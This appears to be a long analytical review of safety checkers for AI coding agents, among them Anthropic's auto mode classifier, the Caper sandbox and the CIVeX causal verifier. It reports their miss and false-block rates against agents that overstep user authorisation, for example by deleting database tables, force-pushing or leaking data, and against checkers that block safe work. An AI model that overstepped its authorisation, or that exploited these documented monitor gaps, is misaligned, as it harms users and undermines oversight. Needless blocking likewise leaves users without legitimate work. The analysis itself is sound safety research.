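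A line of ordinary code that blocks every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped those 16, and cut the misses in that run from 22 to 6. This is a good example of a step that a language model doesn't need to decide. (The code might also block some authorised actions that the model had wrongly given a low rating, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many there were.)

The rules helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. If these results held up in practice, a clear request would help more than any improvement in the checker.

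Yang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code reason only about actions that a short first stage hasn't allowed. But there is separate evidence that explicit rules help checkers that write no reasoning. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested decision models, which produce no text and answer each question in a list with a probability. The questions were rules, such as whether an action permanently deletes data. One version of the questions defined each rule in a sentence, and the other added examples of what does and doesn't count.

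All 23 models caught more hazards with the examples than with the short definitions, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them also raised fewer false alarms. With the examples, the share of hazards that Jev 1.14 missed fell from 10.7% to 1.8%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. It took about an eighth of a second to answer.

Beno also replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions. The ten strongest models caught almost exactly as many hazards as before, so they weren't just matching words. Six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points.

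These results should be discounted somewhat because Beno is affiliated with Agent Approve, whose policy engine the study was meant to serve, and because language models wrote both the test cases and their labels. The examples also state boundaries that the labellers used. This is the same circularity as in the scope statements, but milder, because the models that wrote the examples hadn't seen the cases. The examples still helped 22 of the 23 models on 16 new scenarios.

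### Who writes the rules

The most valuable rule to write down is probably which objects an agent may act on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a US government model of access control, in which a decision depends on who is acting, the action, the object it affects and the environment. They kept the actor fixed and varied how clearly a request specified the other three, which gave 2,208 versions of 69 tasks. Agents changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Agents chose the wrong target mainly because the request was vague about the object. Signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely made them less likely to act.

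But people may not want to write such rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action themselves, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

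The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postpones the decision. When asked, they mostly said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

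This is a problem for anyone who hopes users will state their rules, but it isn't evidence that stated rules fail. "Ask" is hardly a rule, and the categories were far broader than Yang and colleagues' scope statements. A rule about deleting things, for example, applies equally to the user's own files and a colleague's. Yan also compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, so the rules may not be the only reason for the gap.

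A system that applies rules in software may still rely on a language model. Yan built a working version in which a model sorts each tool into categories and fixed code then applies the user's rule. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, the model's label for the main kind of action matched people's labels 90% of the time. If the model confidently miscategorizes a tool, the code applies the wrong rule.

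### Showing the checker what a command did

Even with a complete rule, a checker has to know what a command will do, and it can't always tell from the command's text. For example, "make clean" runs whatever steps a project's Makefile lists under "clean", so it may delete temporary build files in one project and source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that finds out by running the command first:

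1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox, an isolated environment without network access where the agent does its work.
2. It runs the command there, traces what the command does and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the trace into a short report of changed files, attempted network connections, output and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
4. A language model reads the user's request, the history, the command and the report, and then allows or blocks the command.
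5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one task, the user asked for a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's checker allowed it. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

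To test this systematically, Wu and colleagues made 102 tasks where a tool that the user asks for also destroys a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any checking, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The same checker model then received different amounts of information:

| What the checker received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
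|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full history | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full history and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full history and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The row with predicted effects comes closest to testing whether thinking can replace observation. For this row, a model read the command and the files it refers to, then predicted what would happen. These predictions prevented as much harm as the real report did, but the checker still blocked most of the harmless twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the model couldn't read, and 46% of those whose tool was a short readable script. The script's code contained the relevant facts, so missing information can't fully explain the errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that the checker is uncertain when it has only a prediction, and that it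 tends to block when uncertain.

The report also didn't compensate for a weak model. With a weaker checker, it reduced the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The checker apparently approved more actions because of the report but failed to detect the damage described in it.

Wu and colleagues designed these tasks so that the harm would be invisible in the text, which favors Caper. A fairer test is SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks with many kinds of harm. On SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% for the best of six existing systems and 19.7% with no checking. Wu and colleagues corrected what they considered false alarms in SABER's scoring, but Caper also led under the original scoring (9.0% against 16.0%). Caper added only about half a second per allowed command and cost $0.019 per task,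 compared with $0.017 for the same checker without the report.

A sandbox can't undo an email, a payment or a change to a remote service, so Caper has to block the network and record only the attempt. A tool might also behave differently the second time, or detect the sandbox and wait. Even an accurate report would show only that the agent had deleted a colleague's folder, and the checker would still need to know whether that was allowed.

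### Computing the verdict

One run in a sandbox also can't show whether an action that causes no alarming changes will help. It may take weeks of use, for instance, to see whether a new database index speeds up a system. The evidence for such questions is usually a record of past results, which a hidden confounder can make misleading. Rovai's CIVeX deals with this by using a fixed procedure, rather than a language model, to reach the verdict. Rovai illustrates it with an agent that proposes to add an index to a database table.

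Someone first commits to a causal graph, which shows what affects what. The outcome here is the number of milliseconds saved. The number of queries and the number of writes both affect whether engineers add an index and how much time is saved, so each has an arrow to the index and to the outcome. The index also has an arrow to the outcome. The graph has no two-headed arrow, so it rules out a hidden confounder.

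**Test whether the effect can be identified.** An effect is identifiable if the graph implies that one could calculate it from the records, given enough of them. CIVeX looks for a set of recorded factors that, once held constant, leaves no other source of association between the action and the outcome. Queries and writes are such a set in this example. If z stands for a combination of the two, the effect is

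effect = Σ P(z) × [average outcome with the index at z − average outcome without it at z]

where the sum runs over all values of z. This is the same method as comparing quiet periods only with quiet periods in the cache example.

CIVeX fits a linear regression that predicts the time saved from the index, queries and writes. The estimated effect is 3.10 milliseconds, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 2.85. This implies a standard error of about 0.15, since 3.10 − 1.645 × 0.15 ≈ 2.85.

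**Decide.** CIVeX executes the action if the lower bound is at least zero and the action's cost is within a set limit. Otherwise, it rejects the action. The index passes both tests. CIVeX stores the graph, the argument for identification, the estimate and a fingerprint of the data so an auditor can repeat the decision.

If the graph had contained a two-headed arrow between the index and the outcome, CIVeX would not have calculated an estimate. It would have requested an experiment if the action was cheap and reversible, and abstained if not. CIVeX tests for identification before it calculates anything, so a favorable estimate can't affect the test.

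The idea of acting only on a cautious lower bound is older than language agents. Rovai's follow-up traces it to 2015 work by Philip Thomas and colleagues on choosing decision policies from past data. That work led to algorithms that return "no solution found" when they can't establish that a policy is safe.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Rovai proves that the probability that an action is both harmful and executed by CIVeX is at most 5%. CIVeX executes an action only when the lower bound on its effect is at least zero. A harmful action has a true effect below zero, so if CIVeX executes one, the bound must be above the true effect. With a valid 95% bound, this happens at most 5% of the time.

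The proof needs four conditions:

- The graph is correct.
- Taking the action in one case doesn't change the outcome in another.
- For every combination of the recorded factors, there was some chance that people would take the action and some chance that they wouldn't.
- The estimate and its bound are statistically valid, which in practice means that the regression suits the data.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits harmful executions as a share of all actions reviewed rather than of those executed. If an agent proposed only harmful actions, CIVeX could let 5% of them run without breaking the guarantee, and every action that ran would be harmful. Rovai acknowledges this when stating the result, but elsewhere describes the 5% as a limit per executed action, which the proof doesn't support.

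The graph's correctness is the condition most likely to fail, because CIVeX does not check the graph. As with Yang and colleagues' scope statements, the procedure works well when someone has already supplied the right answer to the hardest part. In later tests, Rovai found that leaving out a single two-headed arrow is enough to bring harmful executions back.

### Results outside the benchmark

Rovai's largest test outside Causal-ToolBench uses IHDP, a standard dataset in causal inference. The children's characteristics come from a real US trial of support for infants, but the outcomes are simulated, so the true effect for each child is known. In 487 of the 7,470 decisions, the treatment would have done harm. CIVeX executed 10 of those 487 (a miss rate of about 2%, or 0.13% of all decisions), while treating every child would have executed all of them. CIVeX correctly executed 93.4% of all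 decisions, and the maximum possible was 93.5%.

This is a good result, but IHDP covers only the easy part of the problem. The graph treats all 25 recorded characteristics as possible confounders and includes no hidden ones, so the effect is always identifiable in principle. CIVeX made the same 10 errors with its experiments turned off, so its safety on IHDP came from the adjustment and the lower bound.

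Rovai also used real click records from an online shop, where CIVeX had to decide which of 48 items were more popular than average. It made no false executions, while a naive rule made 8, but both were right on 56.2% of items. The published figures imply that 27 of the 48 items were below average, so refusing all 48 would also have been right 56.2% of the time. CIVeX therefore appears to have approved nothing. If so, its lack of false executions on this data shows only that it was cautious.

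### How much depends on experiments

On Causal-ToolBench, Rovai measured what CIVeX achieves without experiments by turning every "experiment" verdict into an abstention. The figures are average scores per case:

| | Moderate confounding | Adversarial confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | +1.43 | +0.99 |
| CIVeX without experiments | +2.04 | +0.99 |
| CIVeX | +2.29 | +2.23 |

Most of the gain over refusing everything comes from identification and the lower bound when confounding is moderate, but all of it comes from experiments when confounding is adversarial. The causal analysis is still important in the adversarial case because it shows that the records can't be trusted, but by itself it can only lead the agent to stop.

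The experiments are also idealised, because none of their 500 records is ever lost or mismeasured. The benchmark's equations give such a trial a standard error of about 0.24 units, while a typical harmful action does 2.5 to 3.5 units of damage. A trial this precise would almost never mistake a harmful action for a beneficial one, so the absence of false executions is expected once the graph has sent the case to a trial.

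Each experiment costs only 0.05 units. In Rovai's follow-up, CIVeX ran 741 experiments for 1,050 proposed actions when it had the correct graph. At that rate, it would do no better than refusing every action if each experiment cost about 1.9 units, roughly three quarters of the value of a typical beneficial action. The real cost might well be far lower for a cache setting that engineers can switch on and off. But running 500 randomised repetitions of a database migration would cost far more than the migration could gain, and deleting a folder with no backup couldn't be repeated at all.

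## Does reasoning stop bad actions or clear false alarms?

Two tests of action checkers found different effects of reasoning, but differences in their setups help reconcile the results. On Causal-ToolBench, Rovai's reasoned checkers let far fewer harmful actions run than the one-word checker did. In auto mode, the checking system in Claude Code, adding a reasoned verdict after the one-word verdict raises the share of unauthorised actions that get through from 6.6% to 17% but nearly eliminates false blocks. In each test, the checker instructed to be cautious missed fewer bad actions. Auto mode's reasoned checker also never receives the actions that the one-word checker let through, so it cannot catch them.

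### How auto mode works

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many had probably stopped reading them closely. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, hands most of these decisions to software:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control.
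2. For most other actions, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its final instruction tells it to "err on the side of blocking". If it answers "no", the action runs.
3. If it answers "yes", the model gets the same prompt again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before giving a verdict. This verdict decides the matter.

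The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its results, and Anthropic's current documentation gives Claude Sonnet 5 as the default.

This arrangement takes little extra computation, because the model reasons only about flagged actions and the software can reuse nearly all of its earlier processing of the prompt. After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the user has to step in.

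### What the second look changed

Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, which it used to measure false blocks. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic data leaks, such as sending confidential data to an outside server. Many of these leaks were disguised.

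| Test set | Error | One-word stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions (10,000) | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions (52) | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks (1,000) | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned stage's own decisions can be worked out from these figures:

| Test set | Flagged by the one-word stage | Still blocked after reasoning | Cleared by reasoning |
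|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions | 850 | 40 | 810 (95%) |
| Overeager actions | 48.6 | 43.2 | 5.4 (11%) |
| Synthetic data leaks | 982 | 943 | 39 (4%) |

(The overeager row has fractions because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The reasoned stage was quite good at telling false alarms from overeager actions. If it had cleared 95% of the flagged actions at random, about 96% of the overeager actions would have run instead of 17%. The 11% error rate is rough because it is based on about five errors among 49 flagged actions. The true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 22%.

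### Why misses could only rise

Let m and f be the one-word stage's miss rate and false-block rate, and let c be the share of its flags that the reasoned stage clears, measured separately for bad and acceptable actions. The whole system's error rates are then

miss rate = m + (1 − m) × c(bad)

false-block rate = f × (1 − c(acceptable))

The first stage missed 6.6% of overeager actions, and the reasoned stage cleared 11.1% of those it flagged, so the combined miss rate is 0.066 + 0.934 × 0.111 = 0.17. Because the reasoned stage reviews only flagged actions, it can't reduce misses or add false blocks. Even a perfect reasoned stage would have left the miss rate at 6.6%.

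The order of the two checks therefore decides which error can improve. For illustration, suppose that the reasoned checker clears 95.3% of acceptable actions and 11.1% of overeager ones, whatever the one-word checker has said about them:

| Arrangement | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One-word checker alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Reasoned checker alone | 11.1% | 4.7% |
| Reasoned checker reviews only flagged actions | 17% | 0.4% |
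| Reasoned checker reviews only allowed actions | 0.7% | 12.8% |

The same reasoned checker more than doubles the miss rate in the third row and cuts it by about 90% in the fourth. Its real performance would differ, because the acceptable actions that the one-word checker allowed are probably easier to judge than average, and the bad actions that it missed are probably harder.

Anthropic's figures imply that the reasoned checker would miss between 10.4% and 17% of the overeager set if it reviewed every action. The lower figure includes only the flagged actions it cleared, and the higher one assumes it would also allow every action the one-word stage missed. Both are above the one-word checker's 6.6%, so the reasoned checker is more lenient with these instructions. But its false-block rate could be as low as 0.4%, compared with 8.5% for the one-word checker, so it may simply have a different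 operating point, and the results don't show that reasoning made the model a worse judge.

### What the trade is worth

Anthropic deliberately tuned the one-word stage to catch more overeager actions than the reasoned stage, and accepted the resulting 8.5% false-block rate.

On its own, the one-word stage would be very tiresome, because an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 acceptable actions. With both stages, it would reach the limit after about 5,000.

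Adding the reasoned stage prevents false blocks but lets more bad actions run, and the ratio between the two depends on how common bad actions are. If 100 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are overeager, the stage lets about 10 more of them run and prevents about 800 false blocks, or 77 for each additional bad action. If only 10 in 10,000 are overeager, it prevents nearly 780 for each additional bad action. Rovai's scoring rule penalizes a harmful execution, on average, less than twice as much as a false block, so the reasoned stage is clearly worth adding under that rule. It may not be worth adding for someone whose agent can reach a production database, where one more missed bad action could do far more harm than 77 interruptions.

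### Mistaking a remark for consent

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. These actions included deletions, infrastructure changes and forced pushes (commands that overwrite a code repository's shared history). In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the checker treated this as permission for a forced push. In another, the checker treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

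This account may rest on very few cases. The reasoned stage cleared only about five of the 52 overeager actions, and the one-word stage writes no reasons, so its misses don't show what the model detected. The written reasons may also merely justify a verdict the model had already reached, as some of the experiments on early decisions suggest.

Another of Anthropic's results does fit the explanation. When the checker was given only the agent's commands and none of the user's messages, it had the lowest miss rate of the versions Anthropic tried, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the user's messages, a checker can't mistake a remark for consent, but it also can't detect real consent.

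The reasoned stage may be especially prone to misreading consent. The checker is prompted to compare the action with a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then the user's intent. A model that works through these steps in writing will look for something the user said that could justify a flagged action, and a long session usually contains a remark that comes close. This is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't report how often each stage makes this mistake.

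The prompt already contained a rule against such readings. Under that rule, everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a batch deletion. The rule evidently wasn't enough, whereas Yang and colleagues' scope statements prevented most errors. This may be because a scope statement gives the checker specific conditions to check for each target, such as who owns a file. With a general rule about consent, the checker must still judge whether a particular remark covers a particular action. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

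The current rules are more specific. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a forced push but "force-push this branch" does. The user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is too vague because it names no branch. An approval normally covers one action, which addresses the checker's tendency to extend earlier approvals. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, no approval counts, so the checker doesn't have to interpret consent. The guide gives no error rates, so it isn't clear how much these rules have reduced the 17%.

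Anthropic has reported that its checker missed fewer attacks when given more information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by adding details about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

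### Compared with people

Auto mode's 17% miss rate should be judged against its usual alternative, a person clicking through permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode reviewed the same commands and stopped 937 (89%).

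| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Letting either a tester or auto mode block a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

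The 13.6% probably underestimates how a careful developer would do. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed their own work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. Still, the gap is so large that more careful testers would probably have narrowed but not closed it.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands and reports no false-block rate for either side, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also reports only the final verdicts, so readers cannot tell how much the reasoned stage helped or hurt.

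Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

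### Which checker was told to be careful

The Causal-ToolBench and auto mode results look less contradictory side by side. The figures for Causal-ToolBench are for Claude Opus 4.7 in the adversarial cases:

| | Causal-ToolBench | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Checker told to be cautious | Reasoned | One-word |
| Actions the reasoned checker reviewed | All | Only flagged ones |
| Misses, one-word → with reasoning | 22.5% → 0% | 6.6% → 17% (overeager actions) |
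| False blocks, one-word → with reasoning | 27.7% → 63.5% | 8.5% → 0.4% |

Rovai told the reasoned checker to abstain when in doubt but did not tell the one-word checker to do so. Anthropic told the one-word checker to lean towards blocking and replaced that instruction for the reasoned stage. In both tests, the checker with the cautious instruction missed fewer bad actions and blocked more good ones. Lowering a checker's threshold for blocking would have the same effect, with or without reasoning.

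Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's checker to Claude Opus 5.5 and accidentally tested a cautious first stage by itself. Opus refused every request at the reasoned stage, so the one-word verdict decided every case. Compared with Sonnet 5 and a working reasoned stage, misses fell and false blocks rose. The two runs used different models, but misses and false blocks changed in the same directions as in Anthropic's results.

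In Rovai's moderate cases, the longer prompt with reasoning reduced both misses and false blocks. A stricter setting alone can't do that, so caution can't fully explain the results. The kind of action may also matter. Rovai's checkers had to decide whether past records established an effect, which can be done in definite steps, while auto mode's checker often has to decide what a user meant.

Reasoning can therefore reduce either missed bad actions or false alarms. Which it reduces depends partly on the instructions and on which actions the reasoned checker reviews. Someone mainly worried about missing bad actions could have it review the actions that a one-word checker allows, but this would cost far more than reviewing the ones that checker blocks, because most actions are allowed.

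### A test that would settle it

A fair test would get both one-word and reasoned verdicts on every action, use the same wording about caution for both, and compare how many bad actions each misses at the same false-block rate. Anthropic's test didn't do this. Its reasoned stage reviewed only flagged actions, and the final instruction asked for reasoning but also dropped the advice to lean towards blocking.

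Anthropic could easily collect some of the missing data by running the reasoned checker on the 9,150 real actions that the one-word stage allowed and the three or four overeager actions that it missed. This would give the reasoned checker's own error rates. Anthropic could then raise the probability of "yes" that the one-word checker requires before it blocks an action, until both checkers had the same false-block rate.

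The test may or may not favor reasoning. Suppose the two-stage system keeps its 17% miss rate at a 0.4% false-block rate. If the one-word checker also missed about 17% at that false-block rate, adjusting its threshold would work as well and reasoning would be unnecessary. If it missed half, reasoning would justify the extra computation. When Chegini and colleagues ran a similar matched comparison on text, their trained model did much worse with reasoning at a 1% false-block rate, because its confidence became extreme. Auto mode's checker is a much stronger model with a different task, so that result may not carry over. If its confidence is just as extreme after reasoning, adjusting the threshold may not be precise enough to match the false-block rates, and the test would have to vary the wording about caution instead.

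The 52 overeager actions are also too few. Suppose only the one-word checker misses 10% of bad actions, only the reasoned checker misses a different 4%, and the two agree on the rest. A test would need about 300 bad actions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Many of these should be actions where the user said something related but didn't give permission, since those seem to be the ones that auto mode's reasoned stage lets through.

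## Why checkers fail when the evidence misleads them

A checker that approves an action whenever past results look better with it than without it will approve every harmful action that looks beneficial in the records. Rovai states this as the first of two propositions about checkers. If such actions make up a share p of all proposed actions, the checker's false-execution rate is at least p. Over H actions, its expected loss is at least p × H × the average harm those harmful actions do.

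When a harmful action looks beneficial, the checker approves it, and that approval is a false execution. This happens in a share p of all cases, so the false-execution rate is at least p. The loss from these executions is the total harm they do. If the checker considers only whether an action looks beneficial or harmful, its false-execution rate is exactly p, because it never approves an action that looks harmful.

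Beneficial actions that look harmful don't count towards p, since stopping them does no damage. Rovai's appendix is imprecise here and counts every reversed sign, which would make the bound false. The sign is reversed in about 76% of the adversarial cases, but only 45.5% of the actions are harmful, so no checker could have a false-execution rate of 76%.

Rovai also varied the strength of the hidden factor, a number that sets how much the factor affects both people's choices and the outcome. The standard adversarial cases use a strength of 2.5. The middle column gives the distortion implied by the benchmark's equations.

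| Strength of hidden factor | Distortion (units) | False executions by the sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.1% |
| 2.5 | 3.3 | 30.5% |
| 3.0 | 4.1 | 44.1% |
| 4.0 | 5.8 | 45.6% |

Harmful actions subtract about 3.1 units on average, so the rule is safe until the distortion approaches that size, and then it fails quickly. At the highest distortion strengths, it approves almost every harmful action. Anyone relying on such a rule would get little warning, because it makes almost no errors up to a strength of 1.5.

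The proposition applies only to checkers that decide by the sign. In the standard adversarial cases, the sign rule missed 62% of the harmful actions, while Opus giving one-word verdicts missed 22.5%, so Opus must have used something besides the sign. The proposition therefore explains the sign rule's failures, but not those of a language model that also has the causal graph.

### How the two reasoned checkers went wrong

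A checker's error points to poor reasoning rather than misleading input if an ideal reasoner would have got the case right with the same input. On Causal-ToolBench, CIVeX is close to an ideal reasoner. It received the same graphs and records as the language models and let no harmful action run. The reasoned checkers also had a written rule for each verdict. Hidden facts alone therefore can't explain their errors.

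Sonnet made most of its errors when the evidence wasn't misleading. It let 24 harmful actions run in the moderate cases, where the association always had the right sign. Each of those actions looked harmful in the records, and the prompt told Sonnet to execute only if the lower confidence bound was zero or higher. Sonnet may have misread the interval or failed to apply the rule, or the software may have misread the verdict when extracting it from a long free-text reply.

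The six adversarial errors are harder to classify. The numbers may have supported the action in some of them. Sonnet either overlooked the two-headed arrow or asked for a trial and then misjudged the results.

Rovai's explanation is that an algorithm always enforces the rule about the bound, while a language model enforces it only when its reasoning is correct. This fits both sets of errors, but Rovai inferred it from the totals and didn't classify the mistakes in the written reasoning.

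Opus made the opposite mistake and passed up safe trials in many adversarial cases. Rovai reports that this happened in 35% of cases, but that figure seems to include every good action that Opus failed to run, even those that CIVeX also stopped because no trial was possible. Opus failed to run about half of the good actions that CIVeX ran.

The prompt's last piece of advice, "When in doubt, abstain," can't be the whole explanation, because Opus had the same advice in the moderate cases and ran as many good actions there as CIVeX did. The advice may matter only when there is a reason for doubt, such as a good action that looks harmful.

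Two rules in the prompt that can conflict may also have contributed. One is to reject actions with a negative lower bound, and the other is to run an experiment when the effect is unidentifiable and a reversible trial is allowed. Most good actions in the adversarial cases have both a negative lower bound and an unidentifiable effect. The prompt lists the rejection rule first, whereas CIVeX first checks whether the effect is identifiable. A model that applied the rules in the prompt's order would reject good actions that it should have tested, and could execute harmful ones whose lower bound was positive.

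The two worked examples may also have left the checker unprepared for misleading evidence. Both came from the moderate condition, so neither showed an action whose apparent effect was the opposite of its true effect.

All three explanations are inferences. Rovai tried only one version of the longer prompt and lists other wordings and other model families, among other things, as untested. Putting the identification rule first would be an easy change to try.

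Misleading input can defeat even a perfect procedure. CIVeX shows this more clearly than a language model can, because its reasoning never varies. Rovai relabelled half or all of the recorded confounders as hidden, so the graph showed more hidden confounding than there was. CIVeX still let no harmful action run, but its correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of cases. The opposite error, omitting a two-headed arrow that marks a hidden confounder, does let harmful actions run. The permission checks with unstated limits also failed because of their input, since no reasoning could have supplied the missing rules.

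### Can current models tell correlation from effect?

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, was an early attempt to measure this. *CRAwDAD* (2025) illustrates CLadder's two simpler kinds of question with an example about coffee. A "seeing" question asks whether students who drink coffee have higher test scores, and a "doing" question asks whether scores would improve if someone made students drink it. GPT-4 scored 62.0% on the benchmark in 2023, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). Guessing would have scored about 50%.

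Reasoning models now regularly score above 90% on causal reasoning questions, but these scores are weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they seem. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) removed the description of the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions. Formal methods can't give a unique answer without this information, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A simple statistical classifier that used only superficial features of the text scored 87%.

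One of the shortcuts Clarke and colleagues found is the sign rule. Many "doing" questions begin by giving the chance of the outcome without the action and then with it. Comparing those two numbers gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question lists several more probabilities. CLadder therefore resembles Rovai's moderate cases, where the association can be trusted, so a high score doesn't show that a model would answer correctly when the association is reversed.

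Clarke and colleagues suspect that the models learned such patterns from copies of CLADDER in their training data. That is plausible but hard to prove, because a model might also guess the missing graph from the names of the variables. They also found that leading models scored only 48.6% to 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test. This is weaker evidence about action checkers, because CounterBench's questions are about what would have happened if something in the past had been different.

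Tests that let a model run its own experiments come closer to Rovai's task. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated systems with known causal rules. When a question named the comparison to make, 9 of 17 models got at least 96% right with at least one agent design. They did much worse at repairing a failing system, where they had 15 experiments and about 25 controls to choose from.

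In some of these systems, the association pointed the opposite way from the right repair. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 38% of them, GPT-6 Astra 56% and GPT-6.1 Sol 39%. Where a confounded factor merely looked like a cause, the models fixed 53%, 61% and 61% respectively. Reversed evidence seems to make the task harder, but the figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each kind, with three tries per model on each system.

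The models mostly failed before they had good evidence. Opus 5.5 tested a control that really mattered, on its own, in 59% of its attempts, and tested in the helpful direction in 44%. But across all 12 models in the repair test, agents that ran a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time. A checker's task is easier, because the agent has already named the action and the checker only has to request a trial. Given this, Opus 4.7's refusals on Causal-ToolBench are a little surprising, and give some reason to suspect the prompt as a cause.

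More reasoning doesn't seem to make up for biased evidence. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 models designed drones and could observe only the ones that survived. In one scenario a working antenna gives the drone away to the enemy, so most survivors have a damaged antenna. Reinforcing the antenna looks sensible but lowers the drone's chance of survival. The best model's designs survived 68.0% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs.

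More reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-5.5, which scored 66.8% at its default setting, 67.8% at high and 65.4% at the highest. Balancing the data by including the lost drones in the records helped much more, raising the average score across all models from 63.8% to 72.5%.

Some of the shortfall from the best design is probably due to chance in small samples rather than poor causal reasoning. The agents had 200 drones to use in at most 10 trials, and the survival rate in a batch of 20 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. But small samples can't explain the gain from balanced data.

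### Caution that depends on how the question is put

Rovai's two models can recognise a confounded comparison when asked to look for one. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models six business scenarios. In each, a company or team that used AI had better results, but something else could explain the difference. One version of the prompt asked the model to examine the data academically in terms of causal relationships, and the other asked for advice a manager could present at a meeting.

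| Model | Names a specific causal problem, academic prompt | Advice prompt | Advice prompt, then asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column shows the effect of adding one sentence that asked the model to reconsider its judgement in terms of causal relationships, without mentioning confounders or any other particular problem. The models could evidently identify causal problems but often didn't when the user seemed to want a recommendation. In the five scenarios whose wording already assumed that the company would act, only 1 of 200 answers raised a specific causal problem.

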